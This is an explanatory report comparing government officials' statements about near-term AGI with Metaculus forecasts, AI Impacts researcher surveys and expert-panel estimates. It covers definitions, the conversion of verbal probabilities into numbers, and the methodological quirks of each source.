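# Official expectations of near-term AGI compared with forecasters, expert surveys and measured capability

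## How an official statement about AGI can be compared with a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Between 2023 and 2025, government leaders, advisers and agencies began to say it might arrive within a few years. Forecasters and AI researchers published their own dates over the same period, often with probabilities, so the officials' expectations can be compared with theirs. An official might have expected AGI sooner or later than informed forecasters did. The official might also have taken the date from someone else.

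An official statement should be judged both on whether it was ahead of or behind the forecasts of its day and on whether it was borrowed, because a borrowed expectation can also be ahead or behind. A minister who repeats a date from the head of an AI company has borrowed it, and if that date is earlier than most forecasts, the minister is also ahead of them. The example is realistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and its authors checked, noted that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets at the time had their central estimates in the 2030s.

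### What the word AGI covers

Most sources define AGI differently from the plain definition given above. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is accompanied by a list of many definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 1997 definition in the list describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that now needs a human mind. The list also includes press reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to consider AGI achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

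More evidence about what machines can do will not necessarily settle whether a system is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a research team that claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI.

Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues report two medians from one 2023 survey of AI researchers, 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the 69-year gap partly to a real difference, since full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to work, and partly to how the survey framed its questions. They also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from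 when it is used in widely available products and when it has measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

Comparing an official's date with a forecast is misleading if the two refer to different events, though the direction of the error is usually clear. If both name 2030 but the official means something harder than the forecasting question requires, the official expects faster progress than the forecasters do. If the official names an earlier date but means something easier or vaguer, such as AI that "approaches" human reasoning, the wording may explain part of the gap. Questions on forecasting sites tend to set a fairly low bar. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a site has to write down concrete conditions for deciding its question, which narrows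 the target and probably makes the forecast date earlier.

### Predictions, reported opinions, scenarios and precautions

Officials also differ widely in how firmly they commit to a prediction. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, Ursula von der Leyen (2025), President of the European Commission, said in Paris on 11 February, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." This sentence reports other people's opinion, so it would be true even if she thought they were mistaken.

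On 20 May, at the EU's annual budget conference, the President of the European Commission returned to the idea of AI approaching human reasoning and said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." This is a prediction, because "we expect" commits the speaker in a way that "some expect" does not. In *President of European Commission expects human level AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader instead took the sentence as a sign that she had moved towards early dates because of what experts were saying, and not as her own attempt at a forecast. The reader may well be right about where the belief came from, but a statement can be a prediction even if its date comes from someone else.

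A scenario describes a possible future so that planners can test policy against it. Britain's National Risk Register separates the scenario from the forecast of its likelihood. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments take a "reasonable worst-case scenario", estimate its likelihood within a fixed period (two years for malicious acts, five for other risks such as severe weather) and score that likelihood from 1 to 5. A scenario with the lowest score may still deserve a plan. Similarly, a government that publishes a scenario with AGI in 2030 claims only that the case is worth thinking through, unless it also attaches a probability.

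A precautionary statement is an even weaker claim. "AGI by 2030 cannot be ruled out" is true whether the chance is 5% or 60%, so it conflicts only with forecasters who put the chance at about zero. Preparing for that possibility may still be sensible policy. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where planners prepare for dangerous contingencies without waiting for agreement on how likely they are.

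### The test

The comparison takes four steps.

1. Date the statement. Forecasts move quickly: the researchers' median for machines that outperform humans at every task fell from 2060 to 2047 between one survey in 2022 and the next in 2023. Setting an old speech beside today's forecasts would make almost any official look slow.
2. Fix the event and the deadline. "Next year", in a speech of May 2025, runs to the end of December 2026. "Within a year's time", in a speech of February 2025, runs out in February 2026.
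3. Turn the words into a rough probability that the event will have happened by the deadline.
4. Compare that probability with the forecasts available on the day of the statement.

The forecasts in the last step spread their probability over many years. They are usually summarized by the median, the date by which a forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event has happened. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates by which that chance reaches 25% and 75%. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, calculates its community prediction as the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Forecasters with a median of 2031 think AGI is as likely to come by then as to come later or never, so their median should not be read as a prediction that AGI will come in 2031.

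### Turning words into probabilities

Converting words into numbers is the weakest part of the procedure. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public, over half of them Australian, sentences from American intelligence reports that contained words such as "likely", and asked what probability was meant. The official American scale defines "likely" as 55–80%. The readers' best estimates averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, so answers of 60% or 85% were ordinary. Across the four phrases tested, 59% of best estimates fell inside the official ranges when readers saw no numbers, and 82% did when the range appeared in brackets beside the word.

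Answers for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had standard deviations of about 21 points, more than those for "likely" and "very likely". An official's statement that early AGI is unlikely is therefore harder to translate into a probability than a statement that it is likely.

The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* assigns "likely or probable" to roughly 55–75% and "realistic possibility" to roughly 40–50%. The public interprets "realistic possibility" differently. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, asked more than 5,000 people about 19 phrases in an online quiz, and answers varied most for that one. Using the same data, Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated a median of 60% for it, with the middle four-fifths of answers between 25% and 80%. For "could happen", the median was 40% and the middle four-fifths were between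 15% and 60%. The respondents were volunteers, mostly British and American and highly educated, and a wider public might well disagree even more.

A politician giving a speech is probably not using any such scale, and none of the scales includes "we expect". It is safest to read each phrase near the bottom of its plausible range, so that "we expect" means anything above 50% and "likely" or "probably" means at least 55%. If even this low reading exceeds the forecasters' figure, the official gave AGI a higher probability than the forecasters did, and a stronger reading would only widen the gap.

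### An invented example

Suppose that forecasters give AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, and that on the same day an official announces that it will "probably" arrive by 2029. The forecasters have given no figure for 2029. The simplest way to supply one is to draw a straight line between the two known points. The probability rises by 25 percentage points over four years, or 6.25 points a year, so by 2029 it has reached

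25 + (2 × 6.25) = 37.5,

or about 37%. "Probably" means at least 55% on the British scale. The official is ahead of the forecasters by more than 17 points.

The forecasters' beliefs may not follow a straight line, but the conclusion here is the same for any other shape. The chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later, so the figure for 2029 must be between 25% and 50%, and therefore below 55%. The shape of the curve matters only when the official's words correspond to a number in that range, as some of the alternatives below do. The readings of the alternatives come from the British scale, except for the reading of "could happen", which comes from Kucharski's quiz, and that of "cannot be ruled out", which follows from its plain meaning.

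| The official's words about AGI by 2029 | Rough reading | Against the forecasters' 37% |
|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 55–75% | Ahead |
| "a realistic possibility" | 40–50% | Level or slightly ahead |
| "could happen" | 15–60% | No verdict |
| "unlikely" | 25–35% | Level or slightly behind |
| "cannot be ruled out" | Anything above zero | No verdict |

Comparing the official's year, 2029, with the forecasters' median, 2031, understates the difference between them. The median is the year by which forecasters give AGI an even chance of arriving, while the official's "probably" means a better than even chance by 2029.

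The official's position doesn't show where the date came from. A reader can trace it through the sources the official cited, earlier speeches, and what company leaders and forecasters had said in the preceding months. An explicit citation nearly settles the question. An unusual phrase or definition that first appeared in someone else's interview is good evidence that the official borrowed from that person. A matching year is weak evidence by itself, because two people can arrive at 2029 independently or take it from a common source that neither names.

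### The choice of cases and the fallibility of forecasters

The five cases are the British government's scenarios for 2030, the International AI Safety Report, a congressional commission together with a White House adviser, the President of the European Commission, and the Trump White House. They qualify because each includes a dated, documented statement attributable to a particular person or body. They are not a random sample of what officials believed.

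There is also reason to expect official statements about AGI to favor early dates. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, the research project AI Impacts argues that early dates for human-level AI reach the public record more often than late ones. People are more inclined to state a view they think others do not share, and someone who expects such AI within a decade has more reason to raise the subject than someone who expects it in a century. When AI Impacts compared surveys with voluntary public statements by similar groups, the surveys gave dates up to two decades later. AI Impacts called the comparison rough, and it did not cover officials, but the same bias seems likely to affect them. A commissioner who thought AGI was fifty years away would have had little reason to mention it in a budget speech. The five cases can therefore show what these particular officials did, but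 not that governments in general favored early dates. The same bias should also leave few officials on record with clearly late dates.

Forecasters are only a point of comparison and may themselves be wrong. Sarma and colleagues stress that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody's accuracy in predicting AGI can be checked. Metaculus's good record on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event. AI researchers know the technology but have no track record of predicting AGI. One analysis of past predictions, based on a small dataset, found that they tended to place AGI some 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were made. An official who in 2025 expected AGI sooner than all these groups did was out of step with informed opinion but could still turn out to be right. If the statement's deadline falls in 2026, one can begin to compare it with existing AI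 systems.

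## What Metaculus forecasters expected, 2020 to 2026

Metaculus has two long-running questions about the arrival of AGI. The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, opened in January 2020. The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, opened that August. The median forecasts for both moved decades earlier between 2020 and 2023. The weak question's median then moved later, from January 2026 in July 2023's reading to August 2028 in July 2026's, although AI models improved a great deal over those three years. By October 2026 it had moved earlier again, to September 2027.

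### How individual forecasts become a median

Anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus, and nobody stakes money, according to its *Less Noise, More Truth*. When a question asks for a date, each forecaster uses sliders to shape a probability curve over the possible dates. The curve stands until the forecaster changes or withdraws it. Metaculus combines the curves into the community prediction, which excludes forecasts by bots by default.

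The median can move when forecasters join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters put the chance of an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%. The AGI medians can shift in the same way. The number of forecasters on the weak question grew from about 20 at the start to 747 by mid-2023 and about 1,800 by October 2026.

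Forecasters earn points according to how much probability they had placed near the date that proves correct. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the scoring formula is "proper", which means that on average people score best by stating what they really believe. But an AGI forecast can earn very few points. Metaculus averages a score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled closing date, and every day after an early resolution counts as zero. The weak question's closing date is 1 January 2200. If it resolved in September 2027, it would have been open for about 7.6 of its 180 years. The highest score available at any moment on this type of question is 183 points, so someone who had held the best possible forecast since the first day would finish with about

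183 × (7.6 ÷ 180) ≈ 8 points.

The median score on such questions is 14. Honest forecasts still score higher than exaggerated ones, but neither kind earns many points, and the people who forecast AGI probably do it because the subject interests them or they want to be right.

### What would settle each question

The weak question originally had the title "Artificial General Intelligence". Its early text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, conceded that its definition set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate question on human-machine parity. It requires a single system that can do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

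- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the program from a human.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
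- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question also requires a single system, but its tasks need only be possible for some humans:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges have instructions to unmask the machine.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware.
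- Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

Metaculus has loosened the exam requirement in its harder question. An older wording, preserved in the prediction-market copy on Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, required both a 90% average and at least 75% in every subject. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page, *Metaculus AGI Question*, includes only the 90% average.

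For both questions, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria is enough, without a public demonstration of every item. If people dispute whether a system qualifies for the weak question, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The resolution date is then the day the developers first described the system in public, which may be well before the decision.

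By one count, AI has already met three of the weak question's four items. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported in February that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, credited GPT-3 with passing the pronoun test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. All three are OpenAI language models. A month later, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) covered arguments over the claim. An obvious weakness is that the claim relies on three different models, while the question requires one model to meet every item. A newer model can presumably do whatever its predecessors did, but somebody would have to show it. The limit on SAT exams in the training data may also be harder to satisfy than the mathematics, because companies train models on huge amounts of web text and seldom disclose what was in it.

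The post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Turing test the hardest of the four items because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. If Mollick is right, AI passed it before meeting the requirement for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from 1984. The game itself may not be the difficulty. In November 2025, 62 forecasters on a separate Metaculus question had a median of April 2026 for an AI that could learn the game in under 30 minutes, a far stricter limit than the weak question's 100 hours. The weak question's median was about a year and a half later. A specialized game-playing program would satisfy the separate question but not the weak one. The obstacle seems to be that nobody has a reason to put one general system through all four tests.

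The exam and programming items on the harder question are probably within reach, since language models do best on written questions and short programs. Building the model Ferrari also requires capable robotics. The question might stay open for years after an AI could do most office work, because the AI could not build the car or because nobody had asked it to. Sarma and colleagues argue that concrete criteria tend to make forecast dates earlier. This applies to the narrow list as a whole, but individual items like the model car push the date later.

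### The medians from 2020 to 2026

The earliest figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted on 18 July 2023. Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) gave the forecasts of 24 March 2023 only as years remaining. The later rows come from dated copies of Metaculus pages. Dates in brackets are the lower and upper quartiles, where the copies include them.

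| Date of reading | Weak question | Harder question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| About mid-2022 | Oct 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 24 Mar 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | Leong |
| July 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |
| 22 Feb 2025 | No copy found | 4 Apr 2030 (10 Oct 2026 – 18 Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (28 Dec 2025 – 9 May 2030) | No copy found | Metaculus |
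| 9 Aug 2025 | No copy found | Jul 2032 (28 Nov 2027 – Dec 2041) | Metaculus |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 (9 Jan 2026 – 5 Jun 2030) | No copy found | Metaculus |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (13 Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) | Metaculus |
| 20 Mar 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | Aug 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 | Metaculus |
| Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 – 1 Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

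The nearest reading to an official statement of October 2023 is from July 2023. For March 2025, the February 2025 reading of the harder question can be used. For May 2025, the weak question's median of 2 May 2027 comes from a reading taken about two months later, and the harder question's median was probably between its February and August values.

The worst gap in the record is November 2024. An undated copy of the Metaculus forecasts gives a median of October 2027 for the weak question, with quartiles of December 2025 and March 2032, and a median of July 2032 for the harder question. It lists 1,523 forecasters, fewer than the 1,663 listed in July 2025, so it is older than that and may well date from late 2024. Together with the dated readings on either side, it suggests that the median for the harder question was between 2030 and 2032 in November 2024. Any comparison that depends on a more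 exact figure would be unreliable.

### Why the dates fell and then rose

Most of the fall came in 2022 and early 2023. In a LessWrong discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, participants plotted forecasts on the harder question and found that they had drifted later through 2021 before dropping steeply. They suggested several causes from the first half of 2022, including the large language models Chinchilla and PaLM, DeepMind's Gato (a single network trained on many different tasks), and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. One participant added that most people couldn't judge the technology until they could use it themselves, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

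The timing of the shift is uncertain. To one participant, the plot seemed to turn in December 2021, before most of these releases, but another thought the data were too noisy to identify a month. A third saw a single sharp drop in early 2022 and little change afterwards. That reading is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report that the forecast stood at mid-2057 in the middle of 2022, so the table's 2022 row is the least reliable.

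Participants also extrapolated from the forecasts. A straight line through all of them fell by 5.5 years per calendar year and implied that AGI would arrive on 9 October 2025. A line through the data from 2022 onwards implied arrival by 31 October 2023. Both dates passed and the question is still open, which is a good reason not to assume that a falling median will keep falling.

The later rise in the weak median needs less explanation than it seems to. At the end of August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that a weakly general system would arrive by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Suppose that January came, no such system had appeared, and nobody had learned anything else. The first 25% of the probability would be gone. The new median would divide the remaining 75% in half, so it would fall where the old curve had reached

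25% + (75% ÷ 2) = 62.5%.

Linear interpolation between the two later dates gives November 2028. The true curve was probably steeper at first, so the date would be somewhat earlier. The actual median in March 2026 was April 2028, so the passage of time alone could account for the whole rise since August, without forecasters having lost any confidence in AI progress. The median is especially prone to rise this way when a question includes an item that nobody bothers to test.

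Waiting explains much less of the rise in the harder question, which moved from April 2030 to July 2032 between February and August 2025. The lower quartile in February was October 2026, so less than a quarter of the probability, and most likely far less, was on dates that had passed by August. Opinion had changed, and *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, made early dates popular at the start of the year and how sentiment then swung to later dates than before. The number of forecasters also rose from 1,499 to 1,741 over those months, and the newcomers may have been more sceptical. The copies do not show how much of the rise came from each effect.

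Sentiment turned again in 2026. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, dates the change to around the start of the year and points to the growing length of the software tasks models could complete. The median forecast on Metaculus's harder question hardly moved between March and July 2026, then shifted almost two years earlier by October.

The weak question's lower quartile in the October copy is 23 September 2026, which had already passed. This may be partly because some forecasters never updated their old forecasts. A past date is also consistent with the rules, because a system announced before then could still be found to qualify.

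### Objections to Metaculus as a yardstick

One commenter on Leong's post said that these forecasts were no more reliable than chance. Another, Vasco Grilo, gave Brier scores that might support that claim. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On AI questions, the community prediction scored 0.240 six months before resolution and 0.254 a year before, based on only 21 and 13 questions respectively.

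Three Metaculus staff members replied with a larger sample. The Metaculus community prediction scored 0.207 on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, its average error was 0.096 on a comparable scale, compared with 0.172 for a forecaster who spread probability evenly over the range. A reader pointed out that Metaculus was evaluating itself, but the results do refute the claim that the crowd is just guessing. They provide little evidence about the accuracy of its AGI forecasts. The sample included questions about company funding and export bans, and the staff members accepted that a good overall record does not guarantee accuracy on a particular question. In Grilo's figures, only one AI question had forecasts from three years before it resolved. A commenter in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* complained that nobody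 had ever shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such periods, and nobody has yet done so for AGI.

The make-up of the crowd is a more serious worry. Metaculus argues that individual biases tend to cancel out, provided the whole group isn't biased in the same way. People who volunteer to forecast AGI on a site with a strong interest in AI may well share the belief that it is coming soon. A median limits the effect of a few extreme answers but doesn't correct a shared bias. *Metaculus and medians* complains that it also gives a novice's forecast the same weight as an expert's if both are equally recent. Still, the crowd has done well on shorter-term questions. In the annual forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, the community prediction beat 99.5% of entrants in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024.

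Herding is possible but hard to demonstrate. The *Scores FAQ* says that a forecaster can do decently by copying the community prediction, so Metaculus hides it for a substantial period in many tournaments. On the two AGI questions, Metaculus apparently hid it for only two days in 2020, so nearly everyone since has been able to see the median before answering. If many of them stayed close to it, the 1,800 forecasts contain far fewer than 1,800 independent opinions. The swings of 2025 and 2026 look like forecasters following one another, but they would look much the same if everyone had reacted separately to the same news.

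One commenter on Leong's post objected that neither question requires anything transformative, such as automating all labour or scientific research, and that the benchmarks only stand in for what people care about. Another answered that the forecast for the weak question covers only that question's criteria. That is a fair defence of Metaculus, but it limits how far the forecasts can be compared with officials' expectations of AGI. The median for the weak question is a date for a milestone well short of AGI. The harder question comes closer, though a system could meet its criteria and still be unable to do much of the cognitive work that people do.

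The forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. Metaculus has a third question, on how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will appear. In October 2025 its median was 32.8 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI put superintelligence in about July 2030, nearly three years before the median date for the harder question. Yet a superintelligence should presumably be able to assemble a model car, as the harder question requires. By October 2026 the discrepancy had shrunk to about ten months. Adding medians is only a rough check, and the superintelligence question had 357 forecasters, a fifth as many as the other two. But commenters had noticed the same inconsistency by 2023, and forecasters have been slow to correct it.

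## What surveys of AI researchers and expert panels expected

The volunteers who forecast on Metaculus may share a belief that AGI is near. AI Impacts tries to avoid that problem by choosing whom it asks. Four times since 2016, it has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and their dates have been later than those on Metaculus. In October 2023, they estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Three months earlier, the median forecast for Metaculus's harder question was October 2031. The researchers were asked about a more demanding event, so the gap of about 16 years probably overstates the disagreement.

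### The four surveys

AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption and to consider only whether such machines could be built, not whether anyone would use them. Respondents are also told to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being accepted on a jury. "Every task" seems to include physical work, which makes HLMI harder to reach than AGI as most people describe it.

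The first survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), went to authors from two machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions at the same two conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) widened the pool to five conferences and a journal, and went to 18,459 working addresses. AI Impacts published the latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for that round, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

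The last two columns give the year by which the researchers collectively saw a 50% chance of each event. The forecasts for the second event, the full automation of all occupations, come from a separate question.

| Answers collected | Results published | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May 2017 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2138 |
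| June–Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| Dec 2024 | Sept 2026 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in the six years to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, and another five years earlier in the 14 months after that. AI Impacts surveyed a wider pool of researchers in 2023, which may account for some of the first shift but can't explain the second, because the 2024 survey drew on the same six venues.

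### What the 50% date means

The 2047 date is the year by which the researchers' averaged forecasts give HLMI a 50% chance, not the year by which half of them expect it. To calculate it, AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years in which the chance of HLMI will reach certain percentages, and others for the chance by certain years. It then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves.

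Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by some year at 95%, 90%, 25%, 20% and 20%. The average is

(95 + 90 + 25 + 20 + 20) ÷ 5 = 50%,

so that year becomes the group's 50% date, although three of the five think HLMI is unlikely to arrive by then. If AI Impacts took the median answer instead, the group's figure for that year would be 25%.

The averaged curve for 2023 is also very wide, reaching 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031 and 80% only in 2110. Quoting 2047 alone hides that the researchers gave a 20% chance to 2031 or earlier and another 20% to after 2110 or never.

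### Who did not answer

The surveys had response rates between 10% and 21%, and the people who didn't respond could have had different views. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. A common concern is that people worried about AI were more likely to reply. Grace accepts that this was probably true of AI safety researchers, but only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. In her main check, estimates of extinction risk were the same among people who had hardly thought about the subject, but she did not report the same check for HLMI dates.

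The known gaps in the sample suggest that a more representative one would have given earlier dates. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented in the 2024 survey, because their employers now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. These staff presumably expect faster progress than academics do, though they also have a financial interest in the subject.

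### Tasks against occupations

The largest uncertainty in these surveys comes from how the question is worded. AI Impacts also asked when "full automation of labor" would be reached, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than their equivalent date for HLMI.

The order is illogical, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so full automation should become possible no later than HLMI, and perhaps a little earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation.

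Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time businesses would need to adopt the machines. The question, which appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), rules out that explanation because it includes the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". However, some respondents may have ignored the instruction or found it hard to imagine a job that could be automated but hadn't been.

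AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random to different respondents. The 774 people who gave dates for full automation were not the ones who gave dates for HLMI, so few if any individuals contradicted themselves. But two random groups of this size should hold much the same opinions, so the wording or the surrounding questions must account for nearly all of the 69-year difference.

The surrounding questions are a plausible cause of the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured specific, hard-to-automate jobs will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". The later date could be the more considered one, because respondents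 had to think about the hardest cases. But they may also have fixed on a vivid example and forgotten that machines able to do everything else would help to automate it. AI Impacts has not settled which explanation is right, and Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey still leaves the size of the gap unexplained.

The gap appeared in several surveys, at about 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi headed his discussion of the 2023 results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

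### What "experts expect" can mean

In 2023, AI researchers gave very different dates in answer to two nearly identical questions. Their answers on human-level AI (HLMI) pointed to the 2040s, while their answers on occupations pointed to the next century. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the answers by combining both questions, using more flexible curves and taking medians instead of averages, and arrived at a 50% date of 2073. It also found that people had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the occupations date, although the original paper gave them equal prominence, so anyone who hears what "experts" think has usually heard the earlier date.

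The choice matters less for an official who names a date before about 2030. A straight line between the 2023 survey's 10% for 2027 and 20% for 2031 gives HLMI a chance by 2030 of

10 + (3 × 2.5) = 17.5%.

The researchers gave full automation a 10% chance of arriving by 2037. An official who said in 2024 that such machines would "probably" exist by 2030, which means a chance of at least 55% on the British scale, was far more confident than the researchers were on either question. For a date in the 2040s, the comparison depends on the question, because the researchers gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and full automation less than 20%.

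The AI Impacts dates are comparable to an official's forecast only if the official uses "AGI" to mean something like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because AI Impacts has no date for an easier milestone, such as a system that can do most office work.

### The delay before publication

The December 2024 answers were published 21 months later. At the end of October 2025, Grace still described them in the *FAQ* as "coming soon". In spring 2025, the latest answers an official could cite were from October 2023, about a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. An official speaking in October 2023 could cite only the 2022 survey, with its date of about 2060.

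Because of the delay, no official could have used the 2042 date before September 2026. But researchers already held that opinion in December 2024, so 2042 is the better date for judging whether someone speaking a few months later disagreed with them. Using 2042 instead of 2047 slightly narrows the gap between researchers and an official who gave an early date. An official who relied on the published 2047 figure in 2025 would have made researchers look slightly more cautious than they were.

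### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and puts many of the same questions to superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May of that year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

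The condition makes these dates look earlier than they are. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is

80% × 50% = 40%.

The unconditional 50% date would be later than 2050, when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%. This is only a rough estimate because it multiplies two medians, but quoting 2050 as the experts' even-chance date leaves out the 20% probability that AGI won't arrive this century.

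The institute's definition of AGI is demanding in a different way from HLMI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Leaving out physical work should make the date earlier, while the 90th-percentile threshold and the need for agreement among panelists should make it later. The panel's date of 2050 is eight years later than the 2042 that AI Impacts obtained in December 2024, even though the panel answered 16 months afterwards, when models were much better. The difference could come from the definition or from the people on the panel, and comparing the two surveys can't separate these effects.

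Questions about what a panel will say are also easy to misreport. The institute asked its experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a slow, moderate or rapid scenario, and the average answer for "rapid" was 23%. It first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but restored the original wording after readers objected, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it.

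Portfolio reports that the median expert on the panel also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. An official who takes an AGI date from one of those company heads therefore probably expects AGI sooner than the panel does.

### Whether current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its respondents how AGI might be reached rather than when. In the report of its 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

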